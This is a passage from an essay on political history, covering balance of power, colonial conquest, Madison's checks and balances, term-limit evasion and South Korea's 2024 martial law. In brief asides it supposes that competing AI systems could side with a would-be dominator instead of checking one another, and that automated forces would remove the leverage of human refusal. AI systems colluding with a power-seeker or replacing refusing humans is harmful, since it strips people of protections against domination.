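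Most of the evidence on balance of power theory came from modern Europe, whose history had inspired the theory. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) therefore tested it on other state systems in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. A companion book by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), *The Balance of Power in World History*, presents the eight case studies in full. Two cover Rome, and the rest range from the Assyrian Empire to East Asia in 1900.

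| State system | Period | Who came to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria |
| Persia and the Greek cities | fifth century BCE | Persia, though it failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| India | 600–232 BCE | the Maurya Empire |
| China | until 221 BCE | the state of Qin |
| Mediterranean | around 200 BCE | Rome |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 CE | the Aztecs and Incas, then Spain |
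| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China |

Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". By hegemony they mean that one state effectively controls the foreign policy of others, which is close to domination between states. Eight cases are enough to refute a claim about all centuries, but they don't show how often balancing fails, because scholars looking for ancient state systems will naturally notice the ones that became famous empires. The book's final chapter therefore counts decades in a larger dataset covering most of recorded history, and finds that balanced and unbalanced systems are about equally common.

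Balancing fails so often partly because each state would rather leave it to the others. Five states with a strength of 1 each can together beat a neighbour with a strength of 3, but if two of them stay at home, the remaining three can only hold it to a draw. The strong state can offer one neighbour a share of the spoils and frighten another into neutrality. It can also divide a neighbour from within. In 229 BCE, according to the Chinese historian Sima Qian, agents of Qin bribed a minister in the rival state of Zhao to accuse its best general of treason. The king had the general killed, and Qin conquered most of Zhao the next year.

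Conquest also makes further conquest easier when the winner can govern what it takes, because taxes and recruits from one province support the next campaign. At some point the remaining states give up and join the winner. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think this happened in China whenever someone controlled the northern plain. In the third century CE, the kingdoms of Wu and Shu allied against Wei in the north, but the alliance held out only until Wei recovered.

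Europe was also luckier because new great powers kept appearing at its edges, first Russia and later the United States, and they joined the resistance when the older states were failing. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* summarises a review essay on four books about the theory, which concludes that the evidence rules out its stronger versions. A weaker version might survive if it claims only that states feel pressure to balance, without predicting that they will succeed. Rivalry does therefore restrain states, but unreliably, and Europe's long success with it owes much to its mountains and the arrival of new powers.

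### The Berlin Conference

Even in Europe, states balanced mainly against powers that threatened them by land. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* argues that balance-of-power theory fits the European continent but not the world's oceans, because sea powers seek access to markets more than territory. The states that had united against Napoleon did not unite in the same way against Britain, although its navy was by far the world's largest. Britain did take territory, but mostly from people outside Europe who had no part in the European balance.

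By the 1880s several European states wanted land in Africa and had reason to fear fighting each other over it. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, invited them to Berlin. Delegates from twelve European states, the United States and the Ottoman Empire met there from November 1884 to February 1885, and no African ruler took part. They agreed on free trade in the Congo basin and free navigation on the Congo and Niger rivers. They also agreed that a state claiming a new stretch of African coast had to notify the others, so that they could object, and had to keep enough authority there to protect existing rights.

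European governments drew most of Africa's colonial borders after the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, in treaties between two or three states, though people often say the conference itself drew the map. The conference's main effect was to make conquest safer for the conquerors. From then until the First World War, no two European states went to war with each other over African land, while Europeans took control of nearly the whole continent except Ethiopia and Liberia.

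One delegate, John Kasson of the United States, suggested that a claim should also require the voluntary agreement of the people who lived on the land. The chairman replied that this touched on delicate matters, and the conference left the requirement out. The delegates promised to look after the well-being of the native peoples, but those peoples could not enforce the promise.

The promise soon failed in the Congo. Around the time of the conference, the powers recognised a private association belonging to King Leopold II of Belgium as the government of a huge territory there. He seemed harmless to them because Belgium was small, and each preferred him to a stronger rival. But his weakness in Europe did not protect people in the Congo from him. His agents took hostages and killed villagers to make others collect rubber. Historians still dispute the number of deaths from violence, hunger and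 disease, but many estimates run into the millions. Leopold kept the territory until 1908, when years of campaigning by missionaries, journalists and reformers helped push the Belgian state to take it over.

### Adwa and Omdurman

Two battles, fought two and a half years apart, show how much depended on whether Africans could hurt the invaders. In March 1896 an Italian army advanced on the forces of the Ethiopian emperor, Menelik II, near Adwa. In September 1898 the British general Herbert Kitchener led an Anglo-Egyptian army against the Mahdist state in Sudan, outside its capital, Omdurman. Sources disagree about several of the figures, especially the Ethiopian ones.

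| | Adwa, 1896 | Omdurman, 1898 |
|---|---|---|
| Invading army | about 17,700 Italians and Eritreans | about 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptians and Sudanese |
| Its heavy weapons | 56 artillery pieces | 80 artillery pieces and 44 machine guns, many of them on gunboats |
| Defending army | about 100,000 | about 52,000 |
| Its weapons | mostly breech-loading rifles, with some 40 artillery pieces | mostly spears and swords, with older rifles for a minority |
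| Invaders killed | about 6,000 | 48 |
| Defenders killed | 4,000 to 7,000 | about 10,000 |

At Omdurman the Mahdists charged across open ground in daylight. Shells began to hit them from more than two kilometres away, followed by machine-gun and rifle fire, and almost none of them reached the main British line. They were fairly strong by local standards, having stormed Khartoum and killed its British governor, Charles Gordon, thirteen years earlier. They also outnumbered Kitchener's army by two to one, so under the illustrative rule each of his soldiers had to be worth two of them. To judge by the dead, each was worth far more, which put the Mahdists close to the position of Hume's weaker creatures.

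Each Italian soldier at Adwa would have needed to be nearly six times as effective as each Ethiopian, and against modern rifles the Italians fell far short of that. Menelik had spent years buying weapons, and Europe's divisions helped him. Italy had supplied thousands of rifles while it hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate, and French traders sold him more through their port on the Red Sea coast. In 1890 the European powers had agreed in Brussels to keep modern firearms out of most of Africa. The agreement failed in Ethiopia largely because some of the sellers did not much want Italy to succeed.

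The Ethiopians won the battle partly because they had rifles and partly because they could attack the Italian brigades one at a time. The brigades had lost touch with each other during a night march, in part because of a bad map. Menelik had also kept his nobles together. Italy had tried to win over Mengesha, ruler of the northern province of Tigray, and signed an agreement with him in 1891, but he submitted to Menelik in 1894 and fought on his side at Adwa.

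Later that year Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence, though it kept Eritrea. But Italy returned in 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas, which the Ethiopians could not match, and occupied the country until 1941. Menelik also used his rifles to conquer peoples to the south who had few firearms, including the kingdoms of Wolayta in 1894 and Kaffa in 1897.

About two weeks after Omdurman, Kitchener steamed up the Nile to Fashoda, where a captain named Jean-Baptiste Marchand had raised the French flag with fewer than 200 men. Kitchener could easily have destroyed them. Instead the two officers had a drink together and waited for instructions from their governments, and in November France ordered Marchand to leave. Marchand's force was safer than the Khalifa's army of 52,000 because attacking it might have started a war with France.

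### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

Superior weapons were seldom enough on their own. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argued that before about 1800 Europeans had little general military advantage over Asians and Africans. They relied on local allies and often had to defer to the rulers they wanted to trade with. Even at Omdurman, two thirds of Kitchener's soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese. The objection is strongest for the early conquests, before steamboats and machine guns, and the best-known example is the fall of the Aztec Empire.

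Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and some cannon. Steel swords and horses gave his men a large advantage in an open fight, but the Aztecs and their subjects numbered in the millions. His most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and cut off from supplies of salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards for about two weeks, but found them hard to kill and decided they would be more useful as allies.

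The alliance saved Cortés in 1520. That June the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men as they fled. The survivors reached Tlaxcala, whose leaders could have killed them but, after arguing about it, chose to keep the alliance. When Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and many tens of thousands of native allies, who fought, carried food and filled in canals. Tlaxcalan porters had hauled the timbers of 13 small warships across the mountains so that he could control the lake around the city. By then smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor Cuitlahuac. Even with steel weapons, the Spaniards probably could not have taken the city without their native allies.

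The objection therefore corrects the account of how the strong win, but it doesn't make the weak much safer. A conqueror with a moderate advantage can make up the difference by recruiting some of his opponents. In the earlier example, ten people each have three times the strength of anyone else, and they lose by 90 to 30 if the other 90 all resist. If they persuade 31 of the 90 to change sides, they win by 61 to 59, even if everybody else acts together. Each recruit narrows the gap by two, because one side gains his strength and the other loses it.

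The British used similar methods in India. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against some 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Clive had secretly promised the throne to one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept a large part of the army out of the battle. Mir Jafar became ruler, but the Company removed him three years later when he could no longer pay what it demanded.

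Accepting such an offer can be reasonable. The Tlaxcalans had faced the Aztecs for generations and had known the Spaniards for a few weeks, so they had reason to fear the Aztecs more. Each group in Mexico made its own choice, and they had no council where all of them could weigh the danger together. Division among rival powers had helped Europeans because a rival ruler might shelter them or fight beside them, but in Mexico it gave the newcomer a choice of partners. Anyone who hopes that competing AI systems would keep each other in check on people's behalf should also consider this second possibility.

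The Tlaxcalans kept their own local government for generations, and the Spanish crown granted them privileges that it denied to other native peoples. But Cortés had valued them because he needed help against the Aztecs, and that need ended when the Aztec Empire fell in 1521. When Spanish officials demanded tribute from them anyway, the Tlaxcalans sent delegations to Spain to remind the king of what they had done for him.

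## The United States Constitution: separate powers and a large republic

The Tlaxcalans kept their privileges only while a distant king chose to honour them. The men who drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 wanted protections that would not depend on a ruler's goodwill. They divided the government into parts and gave each part ways to obstruct the others. Unlike the balance among Europe's states, these checks were planned. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay explained the reasoning in *The Federalist Papers* (1788), 85 essays they began writing in 1787 to persuade New York to accept the Constitution.

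The idea of setting parts of a government against each other was much older. *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies* (2022) traces it to Aristotle, who thought that mixing rule by one man, by the few and by the many might produce the most moderate government. His parts were social classes. The French judge Montesquieu instead divided government by task in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He defined political liberty as the peace of mind that comes from feeling safe, and thought it required a government under which no citizen has to fear another. This is close to Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye.

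Montesquieu thought that nobody could feel safe if one person or body held two of the three powers of government. A ruler who both makes and carries out the laws can write a tyrannical law and then enforce it tyrannically. A judge who also makes the laws can decide a case however he likes, and one who also commands the soldiers can use violence against whoever appears before him.

### Why written limits fail

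Opponents of the Constitution quoted Montesquieu against it, because it let the president veto laws and let the Senate approve his appointments. In *Federalist 47*, Madison agreed that putting legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", even if those who held it were elected. But Montesquieu had taken Britain as his model, and in Britain the king could veto laws and the House of Lords was the highest court. Madison concluded that Montesquieu objected only to one department holding the whole power of another. In *Federalist 48*, he argued that some overlap was necessary, because a department with no say in what the others did could not stop them.

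Madison's evidence came from the American states, several of which had declared in their constitutions that the powers must stay separate. He called such declarations "parchment barriers". Pennsylvania had elected a Council of Censors to check whether officials were obeying its constitution. In 1783 and 1784 the council reported that the legislature had passed laws without the required public notice, violated the right to trial by jury, and changed judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed. Madison blamed the war with Britain for some of these breaches, but not for most. The constitution clearly stated the limits on the legislature, but the state's executive council and judges had no means of enforcing them.

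In Virginia, too, the legislature had taken over decisions that belonged to the courts and the governor. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, complained that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one". Madison agreed that an elected legislature was the branch most likely to seize power in a republic, since it controlled public money and could claim to speak for the people.

### Means and motives

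Madison's solution in *Federalist 51* (1788) was to give those who run each department "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means are specific powers. The president can veto a bill, and Congress needs two thirds of each house to override him. The Senate can reject his appointments. The House of Representatives can impeach him, and two thirds of the senators present can then remove him. Congress cannot change the president's salary during his term or reduce a judge's salary at all, so it cannot pressure either by threatening to cut their pay.

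The motive comes from tying a politician's pride and career to the rights of his office. Suppose a president starts spending money that Congress has refused him. A senator who likes the project still has a reason to object, because presidents court senators largely for their votes, and a president who can spend without those votes has less reason to listen to them. Madison wrote, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." His design relies on senators wanting to keep their influence, whether or not they are public-spirited.

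Madison also wanted the defences to match the danger, so he approved of splitting the legislature, the strongest department, into two houses elected by different methods, and of strengthening the executive with a veto. Other departments had to choose the judges, but a judge who holds office for life soon stops depending on whoever appointed him.

Other democracies use different checks. Miller (2026) complains that American students learn to equate checks and balances with three separate branches, which are only one form of them. In a parliamentary system, the legislature chooses the head of government and can usually dismiss that person by a simple majority. In 1990 Margaret Thatcher resigned as British prime minister, without an impeachment, after losing the support of many of her own party's members of parliament.

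### A large republic

Separate branches do little against a faction that wins elections to all of them. Madison had addressed this danger a few months earlier, in *The Federalist 10* (1787). He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, who share a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or with the good of the whole community. Voters can defeat a minority faction at the next election, but not a majority faction. In Rhode Island in 1786, for example, a party backed by indebted farmers won control of the legislature, issued a large quantity of paper money, and made it an offence for creditors to refuse it at face value.

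Madison argued in *Federalist 10* that a republic benefits from being large, although most political thinkers of the time believed that republics had to be small. A small society has few distinct interests, so one of them may well hold a majority, and its members live close enough together to "concert and execute their plans of oppression". Citizens of a large republic are spread across more positions, as planters, merchants, fishermen, manufacturers and members of a dozen churches, so it is less likely that most of them will share a motive for harming the rest.

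The second part of the argument concerns slow communication. Madison thought that even if most people in a large country share such a motive, they will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. Debtors in Rhode Island could count their supporters in a few taverns, while those in Georgia and New Hampshire might be just as angry but had no quick way to learn about each other. Madison added that people with dishonest aims have to be careful whom they tell, and that they grow more distrustful as they need more partners.

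Distance should hinder good causes as well. Madison replied that it hinders dishonest majorities more, because they have to hide their aims while honest ones can advertise openly. This is right about conspiracies but much less convincing about oppression that most people see nothing wrong with. White Americans could support slavery openly. The first census, in 1790, counted about 700,000 slaves in a population of 3.9 million, and Madison owned many slaves.

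*Federalist 10* also suggests that such oppression would last longest in the states, because each was one of the small societies Madison warned about. He had asked the Constitutional Convention to let Congress veto state laws, but the other delegates refused. In *Federalist 51* he still described the division between state and national governments as a second security for people's rights. That division worked against slaves, because their owners ran the southern state governments and used seats in Congress to protect slavery. In 1846 and 1847 the House voted to keep slavery out of any land taken from Mexico, but the measure failed both times in the Senate, where slave states held a narrow majority of the seats. Because checks make it hard for a government to act, they also protect domination that already exists.

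### Newspapers and "a contraction of territorial limits"

Four years after *Federalist 10*, Madison seemed to take the opposite view of distance. In *Public Opinion*, published in the National Gazette in December 1791, he wrote that the larger a country is, the harder its real opinion is to discover and the easier it is to counterfeit. Each citizen also feels less significant, which may be bad for liberty. He thought good roads, trade, a free press and especially the circulation of newspapers were "equivalent to a contraction of territorial limits" and favourable to liberty where a country was too large. Two months later, Congress set newspaper postage at one cent for up to 100 miles and a cent and a half beyond that, while a letter cost between six and 25 cents.

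In 1787 Madison was worried about majorities in the state legislatures. *Madison v. Hamilton* (Sheehan 2004) describes how, by 1791, he was leading the opposition to Hamilton, who as Treasury secretary had created a national bank and, Madison feared, meant to make the national debt permanent. Madison described his new fears in two other essays that winter, both in the National Gazette. In *Consolidation*, he warned that merging the states under one government might give the president so many powers that he would gradually become a monarch. In *Government*, he wrote that a bad king's hands "will not be tied by the fear of combinations against him", and that this danger grows with the size of the kingdom.

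These arguments are consistent because they concern different threats, one already organised and one not. Slow mail helps a president and his ministers, who can meet in one room, against a scattered public, so Madison valued newspapers in that case. A majority faction is scattered too, so slow mail makes it harder for the faction to organise against a minority, and there Madison valued distance. But a country cannot slow the mail for oppressive majorities alone. Newspapers can carry their messages as easily as an honest majority's, and radio later carried calls to murder in Rwanda.

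### Weingast's ruler and two groups

Madison explained why one branch would resist another, but he said less about why ordinary citizens would resist a ruler who was abusing somebody else. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this as a coordination problem. In its model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler decides whether to abuse a group's rights, and then both groups decide at the same time whether to resist. If both resist, the ruler falls, but if only one does, the ruler stays.

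The payoffs below are illustrative, not Weingast's own. When the ruler attacks neither group, each group has 8 and he has 2. If he attacks group B successfully, he takes 3 from it. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance works.

| Who resists an attack on B | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| B alone | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| A alone | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Both | 0 | 7 | 7 |

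Suppose the ruler attacks B, and nobody expects to meet again. A does better by staying out, whatever B does, since it keeps 8 instead of 7. B can work this out, and resisting alone would leave it with 4 instead of 5. So B gives in and the ruler collects his 3, even though the two groups could have brought him down together.

The outcome can change if the ruler returns every year and tosses a coin to choose his victim. Groups that never help each other each lose 3 in half the years and average 6.5 a year. If each will always defend the other, the ruler expects that attacking would bring him down, so he leaves them alone and each keeps 8. If he tests them by attacking B, A saves 1 that year by not helping, but if B then refuses ever to help A again, A loses an average of 1.5 a year from then on. A does better by helping B as long as there is always more than a 40 per cent chance that the game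 will continue for another year.

A ruler can raise that threshold by sharing the spoils, as Cortés did with his allies. If he gives A one of the three units he takes from B, A gets 9 this year by standing by, and gains by helping B only if the chance of another year is above two thirds. If the ruler always attacks B and never A, then A has no selfish reason to help. Permanent minorities are in B's position, as slaves were in America.

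Being willing to help is no use if the groups disagree about what to resist. Suppose group A thinks a ruler may lock people up during an emergency and group B does not. If he imprisons B's leaders, B will wait for help while A sees nothing wrong. A constitution might settle the matter by forbidding the ruler to hold anyone for more than 30 days without a judge's approval. Even if neither group thinks 30 days is ideal, on the thirty-first day each knows that the other has noticed the violation, and B will know if A fails to act. The ruler knows this too, so he has a reason to release his prisoners on time. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing because obeying them is in the ruler's interest.

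He applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II drove the Whig party out of many town governments with the support of the rival Tories. His successor, James II, removed Tory officials as well. In 1688 leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and James fled. Parliament's Bill of Rights, passed the next year, listed things a monarch must not do, such as suspending laws or raising money without Parliament's consent. The two parties still hated each other, but they now shared a list of limits on the monarch.

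The same reasoning applies to people inside the government. Dragu and Polborn (2021) consider officials whose superiors order them to violate someone's rights. An official who refuses alone can lose his job, but a ruler cannot easily replace all his officials if they refuse together. Each official has more reason to expect his colleagues to refuse if everybody knows what the law forbids and knows that everybody else knows it. South Korea's soldiers had to choose whether to obey such orders in 2024, a choice that automated forces might never face.

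### Presidents who try to stay

Limits on a president's time in office are a good test of Weingast's idea, because anyone can tell when a president has broken them. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers every country with presidential term limits since 2000, apart from some very small or unusual cases. A president's time ran out on 234 occasions, in 106 countries, and there were 60 attempts to get round the limit, mostly by the president himself. The paper reports the share who tried as about one third, though 60 out of 234 is closer to a quarter. Without the strongest democracies, the share rises to about half.

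None of the 60 simply ignored the constitution. Even in China, where the government routinely violates the constitution's promise of free speech without amending it, Xi Jinping's supporters amended the clause on presidential terms, by a vote of 2,958 to 2.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Ask a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
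| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

A third of the attempts failed. Of the 15 failed amendments, 12 ran into popular resistance and two into opposition from the president's own party. Only one failed because of a court, when Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Niger's court also ruled against its president, but he dissolved the court. Courts more often helped the president, playing some part in 30 per cent of the successful attempts.

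In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré had ruled for 27 years and seemed to have enough votes in parliament to change the presidential term limit. In October 2014 tens of thousands of people protested, some of them burned the parliament building, and the army made him resign. Malawi's president, Bakili Muluzi, bribed politicians and banned some public gatherings, but in July 2002 his amendment to the term limit fell three votes short. Churches, students and aid donors had opposed it. Businessmen joined them in opposing a second, milder version, partly because they hoped to get more contracts from a new president, and it never came to a vote. These groups had little in common except that they agreed on when the president was supposed to leave. In Weingast's model, an agreed limit should unite such groups against a ruler who tries to break it.

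Versteeg and colleagues think that an amendment gives the opposition something to organize around, which may explain why amendments failed more often than court rulings or new constitutions. But presidents choose their own methods, and each method except amendment was tried only a few times. The failure rate is also a poor measure of how strong the limits are, because presidents who expected to lose may never have tried. Cases where presidents left on time are just as hard to interpret, since some leaders want to retire. Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, found that presidents obey term limits "with remarkable frequency" in established democracies, where custom, courts and voters all support the limits.

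The two-term limit on American presidents began as a custom. George Washington left after two terms, and no president won a third until Franklin Roosevelt in 1940. The Twenty-second Amendment, of 1951, says that nobody may be elected president more than twice. Mulholland wrote *The Twice and Future President* (2025) after the Trump Organization began selling "Trump 2028" merchandise and Donald Trump suggested that he was open to a third term. Repealing the limit would be extremely difficult, because 13 of the 50 states can block an amendment. But the word "elected" may leave a loophole. The law professor Akhil Amar has argued that a president could stay longer by swapping jobs with the vice president. The courts would then have to decide whether the amendment allowed this. Judging by the cases abroad, the public would be unwise to leave that decision to the courts alone.

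### When one party holds both branches

Madison assumed that politicians would defend their own branch. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes objected that politicians are usually more loyal to their party. Madison had not expected national parties, but they appeared within a few years, and he helped found them. A senator from the president's party shares his voters and donors, and often suffers at the next election if the president fails. When the same party controls Congress and the presidency, politicians in each branch therefore have little reason to resist the other.

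George W. Bush's vetoes fit the objection. He vetoed one bill in his first six years, during most of which his party controlled Congress, and 11 in the two years after the Democrats took over. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* makes the same case about Trump's first term. It acknowledges that courts blocked some of his plans, but adds that the judges who did so were mainly liberals and that the conservative Supreme Court approved his restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. In the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Professor Sullivan*, a legal scholar says that if a tightly united party holds Congress, its president need not fear impeachment and can pardon people who commit crimes on his behalf.

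The legal scholar Gregory Elinson gives the best reply. He thinks that counting which party holds which branch is too crude, since Congress has not mounted a sustained defence of its own powers even when the president's opponents controlled it. He argues that disagreement within a party matters more. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both houses, and had promised for seven years to repeal Barack Obama's health care law. The repeal failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49 because three Republicans voted against it. Thatcher also lost office because of disagreement within her own party.

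Elinson's argument explains why presidents with a majority still lose, but it means the restraint depends on something the Constitution does not control. Blocking a bill is also much easier than stopping a president who is already acting. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to spend money on a border wall that Congress had declined to provide. Twelve Republican senators joined the Democrats in voting to end it. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two thirds needed to override him. In 2021, after a crowd of his supporters stormed the Capitol, seven Republican senators voted to convict him at his second impeachment trial, bringing the total to 57 of the 67 votes needed.

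One remedy is to give the opposition party, as well as the branches, some means of resistance, because the opposition has a motive to resist no matter who controls the legislature. Germany's constitution, for example, requires the Bundestag, the main legislative chamber, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members ask for one, even if the governing parties object.

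## South Korea's martial law of 2024, and what automated forces would change

In December 2024 South Korea's president tried to shut down the legislature, which his opponents controlled. The constitution gave the legislature a strong defence, because the president must end martial law if a majority of all members vote against it. But members had to get into the chamber to vote, and soldiers and police stood in the way. The rule therefore depended on refusal, which means soldiers, officials or workers declining to carry out an order that depends on them.

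The people who close the gates, fly the helicopters and search the building have leverage over a president because they can refuse. If AI systems did these jobs, whoever controlled the AI would have that leverage instead.

### The night of 3 December

Opposition parties, which held 192 of the 300 seats in South Korea's National Assembly, had cut President Yoon Suk Yeol's budget and impeached several of his officials. On the evening of 3 December, he called 11 cabinet members to his office. Several later testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

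At about 10.27 p.m. Yoon declared martial law on live television, saying he had to protect the country from "anti-state forces". Police closed the Assembly's gates about 20 minutes later, but soon began letting lawmakers through. At 11 p.m. a decree took effect in the name of the army chief, Park An-su. It banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the press under military control. Park asked the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, to block access to the Assembly, and by about 11.40 the police were turning everyone away, including lawmakers.

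By then many lawmakers were already inside. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, had broadcast live from his phone on the way to the Assembly, asking people to come, and had filmed himself climbing over the fence. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, 67, climbed it too. Thousands of people came. Some helped lawmakers over the wall and others stood in front of military vehicles. Television stations kept broadcasting because nobody enforced the rules on the press.

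Helicopters carrying special forces landed in the Assembly grounds shortly before midnight. Staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers. At about 12.34 a.m. the soldiers broke windows and climbed in. Meanwhile, Yoon was phoning their commanders. In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), the Constitutional Court found that he told Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, to break down the doors and drag people out, since there did not yet seem to be enough lawmakers for a vote. According to Choi's (2026) report on the commanders' trial, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, he also told Lee Jin-woo, who led the Capital Defence Command, to have lawmakers carried out of the chamber one by one.

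At about 1.01 a.m., all 190 lawmakers present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. Soldiers began to leave the building within minutes, but Yoon said nothing in public for more than three hours. At about 4.27 a.m. he announced that he would lift martial law, and the cabinet approved this a few minutes later, ending it after six hours.

### Orders that people carried out slowly

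Prosecutors counted about 1,600 soldiers and more than 3,000 police officers in the operation, easily enough to clear one building. The table shows what some of them did, according to testimony and the findings of several courts.

| Who | What others wanted from them | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Moon-sang, who controlled restricted airspace over Seoul | Clearance for the special forces' helicopters | Held it back, which delayed the landing by about 40 minutes |
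| Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the Capital Defence Command | To send men in and drag out lawmakers | Replied that his unit could not do this alone, and told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Help in finding politicians to arrest | Stopped writing down the names and did not help |
| Jung Sung-woo, a counterintelligence officer | To seize the computer servers of the National Election Commission | Asked for a legal review, objected several times and told his troops not to enter the building |
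| Troops from military intelligence | To enter another office of the commission | Went in within minutes of the declaration and photographed the servers |
| The police | To keep lawmakers out | Let them through for half an hour, then shut the gates |

Few of these people openly refused. Colonel Cho told the Constitutional Court that he did not think he could carry out such an order, but on the night he raised a practical difficulty instead of calling the order illegal. Even commanders who took part limited the force their troops could use. Choi reports that Lee told his men to go unarmed and that Park forbade the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds.

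The soldiers broke in less than half an hour before the vote, so a 40-minute delay to their flight may have decided the outcome. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* attributes the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to the passive way soldiers and police did their duties. The court that tried the commanders also credited citizens, soldiers and officers in the field, but held that the troops' restraint did not excuse the generals who had sent them.

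Yoon maintains that he was using his lawful authority to alert the public to a crisis. If so, he may never have wanted the soldiers to succeed, but the testimony about his telephone calls makes this hard to believe. Poor planning probably also contributed to the failure. Yoon and his defence minister had told few people in advance, and many soldiers flew to the Assembly without knowing what they were meant to do there. A better-prepared president might have chosen units whose officers he trusted and told them a convincing story beforehand.

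### The verdicts so far

Yoon's party blocked a first attempt to impeach him on 7 December by walking out. A week later some of its members changed sides, and the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85. The Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025, with no judge dissenting on the merits, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

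In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, while prosecutors are asking for the death penalty, and a verdict is due on 26 January 2027 (Hwang, *Two years after martial law*, 2026). A separate seven-year sentence, partly for using his guards to resist arrest, became final in July 2026. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut another sentence, for sending drones to Pyongyang, from 30 years to 23. The charge was that he wanted to provoke North Korea and so create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026).

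Courts have also punished people who followed his orders. Five senior commanders received prison sentences of nine to 18 years in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Kwak got the shortest sentence because he had confessed early and testified consistently, even though the court thought he had done the most to stop the vote. Kim Hyun-tae, the special forces officer who led the blockade on the ground, got 12 years, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘내란 가담’ 군 전직 간부에 중형* (2026).

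Eight other officers went free in October. Choi's *계엄 전 '햄버거집 회동'* (2026) explains that the court acquitted Jung Sung-woo partly because he had objected and kept his troops outside. It acquitted Kim Jeong-geun, who had sent paratroopers to the election commission, because he might have believed that a hurried order was lawful. Prosecutors replied that the court should have considered what the officers realised throughout the mission, not only when the first order arrived. Whoever is right, Kim's case shows that an officer can refuse an unlawful order only if he recognises it as one, and a ruler in a hurry can keep the relevant facts from him.

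### Why soldiers wait to see who will win

For his book *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants in Ghana. He argues that a coup is usually a coordination game, rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or a kind of election in which soldiers support the side they prefer. Most soldiers badly want to avoid fighting other soldiers, and they also want to be on the winning side, so each one tries to guess what the rest will do. If everybody expects a coup to succeed, even soldiers who dislike it join in, and it succeeds.

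Plotters can win such a game by persuading soldiers that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact". This is why they so often seize the radio station first. Generals succeed more often than sergeants because they can spread this belief by calling meetings and sending orders down the normal chain of command. In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister and the head of the secret police sent tanks into Moscow to stop Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. They seemed to control everything, but their nominal leader's hands shook at a televised press conference, and the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank. Commanders began to doubt that the plotters would win. Many delayed, and the coup collapsed in three days.

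An officer in Seoul also had the option of obeying slowly. The payoffs below are invented to show why that can be attractive.

| What the officer does | If the president wins | If the president loses |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys quickly | 2 | −10 |
| Obeys slowly | −1 | 0 |
| Refuses openly | −5 | 1 |

If the officer thinks the president is equally likely to succeed or fail, quick obedience is worth −4 on average, open refusal −2 and slow obedience −0.5. Slow obedience is his best choice whenever he puts the president's chances between 20 and about 77 per cent. Above that range he obeys quickly, and below it he refuses openly. When officers obey slowly, the president is also more likely to lose, so their uncertainty about the outcome can be enough to defeat him.

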